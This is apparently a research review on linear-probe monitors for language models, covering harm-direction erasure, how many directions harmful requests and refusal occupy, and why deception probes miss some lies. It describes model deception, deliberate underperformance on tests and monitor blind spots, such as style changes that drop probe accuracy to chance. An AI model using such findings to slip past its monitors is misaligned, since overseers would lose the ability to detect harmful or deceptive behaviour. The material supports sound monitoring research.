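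Removing the last-token direction from last-token activations lowered the refitted AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40, but removing it from max-pooled activations changed the refitted AUROC by at most 0.01 for plain prompts and 0.02 for chat-formatted ones. After this removal, the max-pooled difference of means kept at least 99% of its length for plain prompts and 89% to 98% for chat-formatted ones, as the sine formula predicts for directions this far apart.

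The result shows that no single vector can be called *the* harm direction, but it doesn't show that a last-token probe misses information in its own activation. Max pooling produces a different vector, which may combine numbers from many tokens. Two monitors based on these two vectors could have nearly orthogonal directions and still miss the same prompts. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the directions reflect one underlying feature or two. For monitoring, the useful experiment would test whether adding one monitor's score improves predictions that already use the other's.

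A small change in AUROC is also weak evidence that a removal did not harm detection. In the same study, adding the chat template raised the average last-token AUROC by only 0.021, from 0.972 to 0.993, but raised recall at 1% false positives from 69% to 91%. In Gemma-3, instruction tuning rotated the harm direction by 73 degrees. On the instruction-tuned model, the base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the tuned model's own direction, but its recall was only 18%, compared with 75%. A removal that changes AUROC by 0.02 could therefore have a large effect on a deployed monitor.

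### Differences in covariance

After linear erasure, the two classes can still differ in how widely their activations spread. One test for this subtracts the benign covariance matrix from the harmful one:

D = Σ⁺ − Σ⁻

For any direction u of length 1, uᵀDu is the variance of harmful activations along u minus the variance of benign ones. The eigenvectors of D whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value are the directions in which the variances differ most. A probe can use the squared distance from the centre along each of these directions. In the earlier example, where the means are equal and the variances are 9 and 1, D has one non-zero eigenvalue, 8, along the x axis.

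With few examples, even two random groups of benign prompts will have different sample covariances, and the largest eigenvalues of D will reflect the largest chance differences. Recomputing D many times with shuffled labels shows how large these chance differences tend to be. Only eigenvalues larger than those from the shuffled labels are evidence of a real difference, and the resulting probe still has to work on new data.

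In the previous section's experiment on gender, sycophancy and safety labels, Avitan and colleagues removed the two leading directions of D after linear erasure, and a small neural network still had an advantage over a constant guess. They then applied a nonlinear method that repeatedly trains a neural network to predict the label and edits the activations to make its predictions worse. The average advantage fell to about zero in the 37 of 39 settings where the edits lowered accuracy on a second label by no more than three points. For safety, the second label was the helpfulness of the reply.

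The second label is a control, because an edit that destroyed the whole activation would also remove safety information. But the result depends on the probe. Avitan and colleagues used a two-layer network with 128 hidden units to measure what remained, and a different network might recover more.

A score that uses the length of the activation h can also respond to components orthogonal to the fitted direction w, because they contribute to that length. Llorente-Saguer tested one such score, the angle between h and w, arccos(h·w/|h|).

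In layers 2 to 20 of the Qwen2.5 models, the angular score kept an AUROC above 0.95 while ordinary projections fell below 0.80. But the angular method also fitted a different direction, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the length. At the layers the study selected for its main results, the angular score's average recall was 61%, compared with 80% for the best projection.

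### Repeated removal and the number of directions

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, fits a probe for a concept, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats both steps on the edited activations until a new probe fails to predict the concept. If the process stops after 30 rounds, the concept does not necessarily occupy 30 directions.

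Jin and colleagues prove that this count can change when the information stays the same. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, and let the label be positive when S is positive. If the activation is (S, N), the probe's direction is (1, 0). Removing it leaves only N, so the process stops after one round. If the activation is (S + N, N) instead, it holds the same information, because subtracting the second number from the first recovers S. The best direction is now (1, −1), and removing it leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. This component has the same sign as S about 65% of the time, so a second probe predicts the label better than chance and the count rises to two.

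In both versions, the label depends only on S, and a suitable edit can remove S alone. The difference arises because the second version mixes S and N along axes that are not at right angles, so ordinary projection deletes the direction in which the probe reads S but leaves part of S in the other direction. The same paper gives an eight-number example with a two-dimensional target. There, the count was two in the original coordinates and eight under each of 50 coordinate changes that stretched some directions at least three times as much as others.

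The researchers also saw the effect in a real network, using features that a video model had computed from photographs of hands. After ten rounds of removal, the AUROC for detecting whether a hand was touching something was 0.599. When they first applied a change of coordinates that stretched some directions ten times as much as others, the AUROC after ten rounds was 0.791, even though they had rescaled each coordinate to a standard variance after the change. Rotating the coordinates without stretching them had no effect.

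Even a routine step like rescaling each number before fitting a probe can therefore change the count. Jin and colleagues accept that the count is still meaningful in the fixed coordinates of a language model's residual stream, provided the report states the coordinates, the type of probe, its penalty and the stopping rule. But the count then depends on the procedure as well as the model, and it does not directly estimate how many directions a monitor needs. Comparing the score with the full activation avoids this problem in principle, because an invertible change of coordinates loses no information.

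INLP also removes other information. Its probes can fit accidental patterns, especially in late rounds when little of the target information remains. To control for this, researchers can remove the same number of random directions, or of directions from probes trained on shuffled labels, and measure how much accuracy on the real label falls. Jin and colleagues ran both controls. They also matched some random directions to the variance of the removed ones, because deleting a direction in which activations barely vary has little effect, whatever it encodes.

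### Information the model uses

Information can help a monitor detect harm if it can be read from the activations, even if the model never uses it. Testing whether the model causally depends on that information requires changing the activations while the model runs and observing its output.

The usual experiment removes a probe's direction and measures the loss in task accuracy, which researchers commonly treat as evidence of how much the model needs the information. In Jiang's transformers, removing one direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third on bracket counting and by 0% to 4.9% on parity and permutations. The information could still be recovered with refitted probes in both cases. The loss can depend on which copy of the information later layers read. If an activation is (y, y) and later layers read only the first copy, deleting that copy ruins the output, while deleting the second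 has no effect.

Jiang therefore used INLP to remove a whole subspace, an approach known as amnesic probing, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random subspace of the same size. On parity and permutations, removing the INLP subspace eliminated 78% to 98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 4%. Information that had seemed irrelevant when only one direction was removed therefore lay in a subspace that the networks depended on.

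The random control mattered most for bracket counting, where INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in an activation with only 128 dimensions. Removing 100 random directions also caused a loss of 31% to 64%. Removing 32 directions gave a clearer comparison, with the transformer losing 83% for the INLP subspace and 4% for a random one.

Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity and removed up to 256 of 768 directions. Pythia lost 71% of its accuracy above chance and Mamba lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random subspaces were removed. Probes could still read parity better than chance after most of these removals, so erasing it completely might have reduced accuracy further. The losses varied widely between training runs.

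A linear probe can read information in a form that the network doesn't need. In one run of a small Mamba network, a new linear probe was almost at chance on parity (0.514 accuracy) after INLP removed 23 directions, but the network still solved the task as well as before. The network may have used a nonlinear form of the information, which INLP doesn't target, or it may not have needed the information at that layer.

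The layer where a probe is most accurate can also differ from the layer where removing its direction lowers task accuracy most. On bracket counting, the fine-tuned Mamba's probe was most accurate (99%) at the last layer, but removing its direction there lowered task accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Removing the probe direction four layers earlier lowered it by 46 points. These drops measure only how sensitive the model is to losing one direction, since information can survive in the others.

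These experiments show a problem with a common method, but they don't show how language models store or use information about harm. A comparable experiment would erase the harm signal inside a chat model and check whether the model still refused harmful requests more often than benign ones, with erasure of random subspaces of equal size as the control. Zhao and colleagues provide the closest evidence on harm. They changed activations along separate harmfulness and refusal directions and found different effects on the models' behaviour. Llorente-Saguer suggests that kind of intervention for identifying how a model recognises harm, which detection accuracy alone cannot do.

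## How many directions harmful requests occupy

Published estimates of the number of directions for harmful requests range from one to dozens, mainly because researchers count different things. Some train a probe for each category of harm and compare the probes' directions. Others compare a harm direction with a refusal direction, or ask whether any direction carries only information about safety. The operator of a monitor instead needs to know how many scores it takes to catch every category of harm at an acceptable false-positive rate.

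### Fifty-five probes with nearly the same direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 single-direction probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each type of harm (such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons) in a set of harmful questions. They trained each probe on only 10 harmful prompts and 10 benign prompts from Alpaca, but used the activations at every token. They took these activations from each layer's attention output, the update that attention adds to the residual stream. On held-out data, accuracy averaged about 0.90 and AUROC about 0.97, and no category was much harder than the others.

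To measure how much the directions differed, they applied a singular value decomposition to the 55 weight vectors. This finds the axis that best fits all the vectors, then the best axis at right angles to it, and so on. Each axis has a singular value σ, and σ² is the part of the vectors' total squared length that lies along that axis. The effective rank K is the smallest number of axes that together hold a chosen share τ of the total:

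K = min{m : (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ}

With τ = 0.95, K was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. By this measure, the 55 probes had nearly the same direction.

Some of that agreement may come from the benign examples. Every probe was trained to separate one harmful category from Alpaca prompts, so anything that distinguishes Alpaca from the harmful questions as a whole, such as phrasing or length, can influence all 55 directions. The probes' highest-scoring words support this suspicion. When Shah and colleagues ran several probes on 300 prompts from another dataset, the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

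The probes also did much worse on outside data. Shah and colleagues combined all 55 by taking the highest probability any of them gave, then tested the combination on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell from 0.90 on the original data to 0.65, and from 0.89 to 0.60 for probes on the residual stream. Accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed high at most layers, so the errors were mostly harmful prompts that all 55 probes scored as safe. Adding directions to a monitor improves it little if they are nearly the same as the ones it already uses.

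In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 and AUROC from 0.97 to 0.96. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, accuracy stayed at about 0.89, but average AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.90, with a minimum of 0.35. Shah and colleagues see the high accuracy as a sign that each category has structure beyond one direction. That may be true, but the test can't establish it, because a refitted probe can do well even when it adds nothing to the original score.

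The 55 refitted directions were also similar to one another, with an effective rank of 1 at every layer once τ was lowered to 0.84. They look more like a second copy of a shared signal than 55 separate signals.

### What an effective rank of one can hide

Effective rank describes the directions as a group, so it can hide a category that differs from the rest. Two arrangements of 55 category directions of equal length illustrate this. Suppose that in both, each category's activations lie four standard deviations from the benign mean along its own direction, and the variance is 1 in every direction.

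In the first arrangement, a common axis accounts for 95% of the directions' total squared length, and every direction deviates from it equally, by about 13 degrees. A probe along the axis catches 94% of the harmful requests in every category at a 1% false-positive rate, so one direction is enough for practical purposes.

In the second arrangement, 53 directions coincide and the other two are at right angles to them. The common axis accounts for 53/55, or 96%, of the squared length, so the effective rank is again 1. A probe along it catches 95% of prompts in each of the 53 categories but only 1% in the other two, the same rate at which it flags benign prompts. If all categories are equally common, overall recall is still 92% and the pooled AUROC is 0.98. The directions are slightly more concentrated than in the first arrangement, yet the probe misses nearly all prompts in two categories. This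 is a larger version of the earlier two-type example, with the missed types making up less than 4% of the harm.

Shah and colleagues' results fit either arrangement. They tested 55 probes, each on its own category, and every probe had a high AUROC. They also used the dominant axis to change the model's behaviour, but did not report how well it detected each category.

### Seven categories in Olmo

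In a smaller study, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace did find one category whose direction differed from the rest. They computed difference-of-means directions for seven categories of harm in Olmo 3 7B at 39 points in its training, using 1,000 harmful prompts per category from the BeaverTails dataset and an equal number of Alpaca prompts. They also computed a general harm direction from a balanced mixture of the categories.

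The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs clustered fairly tightly, close to the general harm direction. Discrimination was further away, hate speech was even further from the general direction, and privacy violations were the clearest outlier. This pattern appeared within the first few thousand training steps and persisted in the finished model, although fine-tuning on example responses moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm. Maruyama and Pace conclude that the categories share a component but also have directions of their own. A monitor that used only the general direction would therefore be most likely to miss privacy violations.

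However, some of this structure was present at step zero, when the weights were still random. The categories already showed a similar arrangement, and the probes had very high AUROCs. An untrained network has no concept of a privacy violation, so these results must come from the wording or format of the prompts.

Maruyama and Pace tested this by having a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. For some categories, AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum even in the untrained network, so the rewritten prompts still contained some superficial cue. Privacy's unusual direction may therefore partly reflect how the dataset's privacy questions are written.

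A stricter test used benign prompts made by replacing the harmful content in each harmful prompt while keeping its sentence structure. With these prompts, the probe scored near chance on the untrained network and its AUROC rose during training, as expected if the probe were measuring something the model had learned. When the benign prompts were also paraphrased, so their structure no longer matched, AUROC was again high early in training. A direction can therefore appear category-specific because the datasets differ in style, and the 55-category study had no comparable control.

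### Harmfulness, refusal and conversations

Zhao and colleagues' work gives a different reason to expect several directions, because it concerns two labels, harmfulness and refusal. According to *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), they found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, whether or not the model refuses. At the token that ends the user's turn, activations cluster by whether the model refuses, even if the instruction is harmless. A model can therefore answer a request whose activations fall in the harmful cluster, or refuse one whose activations fall in the harmless cluster.

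Together with the interventions described earlier, this is good evidence that harmfulness and refusal need separate scores. It doesn't show how many directions harmfulness itself needs, because harmfulness and refusal could each have a single direction.

Refusal also appears to involve more than one direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse disguised harmful requests. They fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from the activations before fine-tuning to those after, and applied a singular value decomposition to the change. The largest component predicted refusal accurately in the later layers. Smaller components corresponded to other features, including fictional framing and role-play.

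The number of components that mattered (the effective rank) depended on the layer and the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With preference training, which teaches the model to favour one response over another, it kept rising until the last layer.

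At each layer, Pan and colleagues also searched the first 100 components for the one that best predicted refusal. That component was nearly as accurate as an ordinary refusal probe, even though every component was almost at right angles to the probe's direction. A similar search among components of the activations themselves found no good predictor, which makes it less likely that the best of 100 candidates did well only by chance. Pan and colleagues infer that the ordinary probe combines several safety features into one direction.

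It is less clear whether a monitor would gain from reading these components separately, because they may be redundant. Fictional framing is also not harmful in itself, since novelists use it too. Reading it could still help a monitor, as formality did in the earlier example, by letting the probe correct its main score for the framing.

Pan and colleagues' method can also miss information about harm, because it measures only what fine-tuning changed. They point out that a feature the model already had, such as recognition of toxic content, may not appear in that change. The number of components they find is therefore a count of directions involved in learning to refuse, which may be larger or smaller than the number of directions that carry information about harm.

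When a harmful request is spread over several turns, the direction also varies with the method used to generate the conversation. Husieva and Alvarez tested three automated methods on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each method, they computed a difference-of-means direction between harmful and benign conversations at the final turn. Each direction separated harmful from benign conversations well for its own method, but the three directions had only low to moderate cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles). The directions from one method, X-Teaming, were almost at right angles to those from the other two.

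Very different directions can still detect the same prompts, so the transfer results are more informative than the angles. Directions generally had their highest AUROC on conversations from the method that produced them, and transfer involving X-Teaming was weakest. An operator who trained a probe on one kind of conversation could expect lower detection on another.

Each direction could partly reflect the writing style of its method's conversations, because the harmful examples were attack conversations and the benign ones were ordinary dialogues. Some of the difference between directions may therefore be stylistic. These comparisons also leave open whether one direction trained on all three methods would work nearly as well as three separate ones.

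Husieva and Alvarez also report that the harm directions aligned only weakly with a direction separating successful attacks from failed ones, their proxy for refusal. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues. However, the harm directions and the proxy came from different tokens, and that difference alone could produce weak alignment, as in Llorente-Saguer's comparison of pooling rules.

### One direction for each domain

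The title of Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models Activation Space*, suggests the opposite. They tested eight models of up to 3 billion parameters on unsafe prompts in eight domains, such as law, finance and social media. They also tested prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions), implicit hate speech and 16 languages other than English.

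For each setting, they used Fisher's linear discriminant to choose the layer where one direction best separated safe from unsafe prompts. At that layer, they trained a logistic regression probe and a support vector machine, which also gives one direction and one constant. They used 500 training prompts per domain or 200 per language.

Each domain and each language had its own direction, so a model needed at least 26 directions to cover eight domains, two other datasets and 16 languages. Ermellino and colleagues therefore show that one direction is often enough within a setting, but the directions may differ between settings. They did not test whether a direction trained on finance detects unsafe prompts about education, or whether one direction trained on all the settings could replace the separate ones.

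Each result is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. The table gives the scores for logistic regression on Llama-3.2-3B, the largest model tested.

| Setting | F1 |
|---|---|
| Finance | 0.990 |
| Law | 0.978 |
| Code | 0.965 |
| Education | 0.928 |
| Prompt injection | 0.878 |
| Social media (three subsets) | 0.800 to 0.834 |
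| 16 languages | 0.750 (Arabic) to 0.835 (German) |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.749 |

The lower scores are less impressive than they look, because a monitor that flags every prompt gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the prompts are unsafe (precision 0.5, recall 1). On implicit hate speech, F1 for this model rose only from 0.756 with 250 training examples per class to 0.766 with 5,000. Ermellino and colleagues suggest that a single linear direction captures subtle harm only partly. They did not compare the probes with non-linear probes or with probes that use several directions, so the limit could also come from information missing from the activations or from disputed labels.

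They also did not report separate results for benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, so an F1 of 0.99 on finance prompts could coexist with many false alarms on innocent questions about fraud. Readers can't calculate recall at a 1% false-positive rate from F1, because F1 is measured at a single threshold, and they did not give the false-positive rate there.

In what they call a causal validation, they also subtracted a multiple of the probe's unit-length direction ŵ from the activations of prompts the probe had flagged, then reran the probe on the edited activations. Nearly all of the labels flipped to safe, while subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. The algebra guarantees this result. Replacing h with h − αŵ lowers the score by α|w|, so a large enough α makes any score negative, and a random direction barely changes the score because it is nearly orthogonal to w. The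 test measured only the probe's output, so it doesn't show whether the language model uses the direction.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that harm detection in Llama and Qwen models is tied to the language of the prompt in late layers, where the safety signal is strongest, but that this link breaks down in Gemma. A single harm direction might therefore work across several languages in Gemma but less well in Llama and Qwen.

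The studies that favour one direction and those that favour many hardly conflict on detection. Shah and colleagues and Ermellino and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment, training a single-direction probe for each category or domain, and found that most of the probes worked well on data similar to their training data. One paper's title emphasises the number of categories, while the other's emphasises the single direction within each. Their results could conflict only on how well one shared direction detects every category, which neither study measured.

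### Whether any direction is specific to safety

A third position is that safety has no linear subspace of its own, of any dimension. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached this position in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* by studying five Llama and Qwen models, mostly through their weights. They computed how safety training had changed each model's weights and took the main directions of that change as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful responses.

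Keeping only the part of a weight change inside the subspace increased both mathematics scores and harmfulness more than a random projection of equal size did. When the training data mixed mathematics with 20% harmful examples, removing the subspace hurt mathematics more than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. These results suggest that the subspace is not specific to safety, because a safety-specific subspace should have mattered more for the harmful training than for the mathematics.

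These results are about weights, while a probe reads activations. But Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions of activation space. This is compatible with the high accuracy of harm probes, because classes can overlap in the directions where activations vary most and still differ along another direction.

For example, suppose harmful and benign activations both have a variance of 100 in each of ten directions and a variance of 1 in an eleventh, where the harmful mean is 6 units higher. Both classes have the same ten main directions, so their main subspaces overlap completely. But a probe on the eleventh direction separates them with an AUROC above 0.999.

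If the features that signal harm are also active in ordinary text, harmless prompts will raise a monitor's score. In Shah and colleagues' probes, the word "weapon" scored 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening kitchen knives, and "threat" scored 0.85 in a forecast of thunderstorms. Raising the threshold to avoid these false alarms will reduce recall most in categories that already score low on the shared direction.

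### Recall for each category

Measuring recall separately for each harm category would settle most of the questions these studies leave open. A researcher would train one direction on all categories together, set its threshold to flag 1% of a large benign set that includes prompts resembling harmful ones, and record the share of each category it flags. The researcher would then repeat the test with a separate probe trained for each category, each with its own threshold set to the same false-positive rate.

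If the shared direction catches few privacy violations, for example, and the privacy probe catches most, the shared direction is missing information that another direction in the same activation contains. If both catch few, a second direction of this kind won't help, and the misses probably have another cause. If both catch most, the shared direction is enough for that category, even if the two directions are far apart. A monitor that runs all the category probes needs a separate test, with the combined false-positive rate set to 1%.

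Shah and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC for each category, and Ermellino and colleagues report F1 for each domain, but neither gives recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Karne uses a fixed rate of 1%, but groups harmful requests by whether their wording is explicit or indirect, rather than by category or domain.

The test needs more data than most of these studies used. With 10 harmful prompts in a category, a recall of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 150 test prompts per category, which Maruyama and Pace generally had, the standard error is about 3 points. The benign set must be even larger, because a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts would flag only one or two of 150, compared with 100 of 10,000.

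## Why deception probes miss some kinds of deception

A deception probe can separate honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly on one dataset and do worse than chance on another. Most of the evidence suggests that the cause is the training data. Deception probes are usually trained on data from models that researchers have instructed to deceive, and a probe can do well on such data just by detecting the instruction. Some failures may also occur because different kinds of deception lie along different directions, so that no single direction detects them all.

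### Training on an instruction

The usual starting point is Apollo Research's probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports that this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading, but sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

To train such a probe, a researcher pairs a simple factual statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, with two system prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researcher feeds the statement to the model after each prompt as if it were the model's own reply, records the activations at the reply's tokens, and trains a logistic regression to predict which prompt preceded it. Natarajan and colleagues leave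 out the last five tokens so that the probe can't use whether the statement turns out to be true.

Both copies contain the same words, so neither is more of a lie than the other. This removes differences in subject matter, but the instruction can still change several things at once. The model may plan to mislead, play a character, prepare to make things up, or just carry forward the word "deceptive" from the prompt. These changes always occur together in the training data, so the probe cannot tell them apart.

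For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the model intends to mislead the user, and the second is 1 when it is making things up. Otherwise, each is 0. If the instruction to deceive turns both on, the honest examples are at (0, 0) and the deceptive ones are at (1, 1), so the difference of means gives the probe the direction (1, 1). A harmless short story (0, 1) and a deliberate omission (1, 0) both score 1 on this probe. If stories make up half of the honest examples, the honest mean moves to (0, 0.5) and the direction becomes (1, 0.5). The omission still scores 1 but the story now scores 0.5, so better training examples fix this probe without a second direction.

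Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe trained with the default prompts wrongly flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if that meant leaving things out. Another probe, trained with prompts about stating the opposite of the facts, correctly scored the same answer as honest.

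### Matching the prompt to the deception

To test how much the prompts matter, Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment and forgery. They trained a probe on each pair, using one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies. With the default prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The table compares the default probe with the best targeted one on four of the datasets.

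| Dataset | Default prompts | Best targeted prompts | Prompts that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a false claim | 0.984 | 0.985 | Almost no difference |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | Fabricating information |
| Deliberately failing capability tests | 0.518 | 0.657 | Concealment |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 | Giving the convenient answer |

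Averaged over ten datasets, AUROC was 0.689 for the default prompts, 0.721 for the best single alternative and 0.797 for the best targeted probe on each dataset. The last figure is too high because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on that dataset. When they split the datasets in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. On synthetic data written for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Matching the prompt to the deception therefore helps, but the labels don't correspond neatly to separate directions. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were closely correlated (0.84 to 0.97).

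The default probe has the lowest AUROC in the table, 0.374, but its direction still carries some information about these lies. Reversing the probe's sign would raise its AUROC to 0.626, most of the way to that of the best targeted probe. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when a role, such as company spokesperson, calls for a lie.

They also trained a probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. Like the default probe, these probes used a single direction, and their AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. One direction is therefore nearly always enough within a dataset, and the default probe's low scores come from a poor choice of direction. However, some of that accuracy may come from quirks of each dataset, and the result doesn't show whether one direction could work for all ten.

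Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, factual statements, tokens and layers. The choice of prompts explained 71% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of statements explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the topic. But the two classes differ only in their prompts, so the choice of prompts would matter just as much if the probes detected some other effect of the instruction.

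### Changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether a probe still works when the model changes its style. Four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. Logistic regression on the last token of the answer had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model.

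Kumar then added a style to both instructions, such as talking like a pirate or writing like an academic. Average AUROC over eight styles fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, about chance, for the largest. Honest and deceptive answers used the same styles, so style could not reveal the label. Kumar suspects the probes had relied on cues such as hedging and shorter answers, which the new styles overwrote.

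Training the probes on more varied examples restored much of their lost performance. Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. AUROC on those unfamiliar styles rose from 0.916 to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.921 to 0.983 for the largest. The probes still used a single direction, so one direction can work across styles if the training examples vary enough.

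Much of the largest model's apparent recovery came from a change of layer, though. In this second experiment, Kumar used a later layer, where the probe without varied training already averaged about 0.92 across the eight styles, compared with 0.485 at the original layer. With the layer held fixed, varied training raised the score on unfamiliar styles by about 0.06.

### A count of zero directions

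Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along one direction, partly because a probe limited to the top principal component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But the top principal component is just the direction in which activations vary most, and the full logistic regression, which also uses one direction, scored at least 0.998. Kumar's probes on five components did better than those on one, but they are single-direction probes as well. If the components are p₁ to p₅ and the probe gives them weights a₁ to a₅, its score is

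a₁(p₁·h) + … + a₅(p₅·h) = (a₁p₁ + … + a₅p₅)·h

A further test counted directions within each of three kinds of deception. For each question, Kumar subtracted the honest activation from the deceptive one, then computed the principal components of these differences. For comparison, Kumar made 1,000 copies of the data with the signs of randomly chosen differences flipped, and counted the components with more variance than 95% of the copies. The count was zero for every kind of deception in both models tested. Kumar concludes that the signal is spread over many features too weak to detect individually.

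But this test could hardly have produced a different result. Principal components depend on the products dᵢdᵢᵀ, which don't change when a sign is flipped, since (−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ. If the analysis doesn't subtract the average difference, the copies therefore have exactly the same components as the real data. If it does, the subtraction removes whatever the real differences have in common but almost nothing from the copies, because their flipped differences average about zero.

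If every difference were exactly (1, 0), deception would clearly have a single direction, but the count would still be zero. After subtracting the average, the real data would have no variance, while the copies would be a mixture of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with a variance of about 1. Kumar's measured variances fit this explanation, since the first component always had between 0.80 and 1.00 times the variance needed to be counted. We therefore can't infer from a k* of zero how many directions deception occupies.

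Kumar's transfer results are better evidence that deception involves several directions. In the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, while a probe trained on that second kind of answer scored 1.000. Moving probes to the layer that suited the new data didn't help on average. But, as with the multi-turn conversations in the previous section, one direction trained on all the kinds of deception together might work on each of them.

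### Deceptive prompts and actual lies

A check on Kumar's labels shows that the probes detect an instruction to lie, whether or not the model follows it. In 29% to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. The 4-billion-parameter model's probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on the examples where the model lied and 0.999 on those where it answered correctly. For the largest model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998.

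Kumar points out that the signal could be an intention to deceive, which would still be worth monitoring, or just a trace of the prompt. A probe that detects only an instruction to deceive would add little, because operators can already read the prompt and most need a probe when a model deceives without being told to.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed deception, where the prompt told Llama-3.1-70B to deceive, with spontaneous deception, where the prompt only gave it an incentive. A second language model judged which answers were deceptive. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). Probes trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

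One direction can therefore detect both spontaneous and instructed deception, at least in this model, but training on instructed examples is a poor way to find it. Luikham measured a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the directions learned from spontaneous and instructed examples, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, which suggests that they share a component. Spontaneous examples may train better probes because they lack the obvious traces of an instruction, or because their noisier labels make the probe less likely to rely on features of one setting.

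The gap was wider for classifiers that distinguished honest answers, fabrications and omissions. Those trained on instructed deception identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for those trained on spontaneous deception. The classifiers trained on instructed deception also recognised 99.5% of the honest answers, so they may have been biased towards labelling answers honest. Some of their misses could come from badly placed decision boundaries, which moving a threshold might fix.

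### Lies that use the same words as honest answers

A stricter test compares a lie with an honest answer that uses the same words. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied such denials in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from four language models. In one Liars' Bench dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they had answered correctly elsewhere.

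Each persona direction is the average activation while a model plays deceptive characters minus the average while it plays honest ones. On Llama-3.3-70B, a direction built from characters who falsely deny knowing things flagged 88% of the lies in this dataset, but also 95% of the honest denials. Among replies with identical wording, the main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, within the range that random directions reached. On this dataset, the persona directions mostly detected the wording of a denial.

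Al Zami and colleagues then built a knowledge direction. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and placed the same denial after every question. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, so it can't come from the wording of the reply, though it could still reflect differences between the questions. On identical denials, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, while random directions reached 0.733 and 0.755. It barely exceeded the random range on Qwen and stayed inside it on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies.

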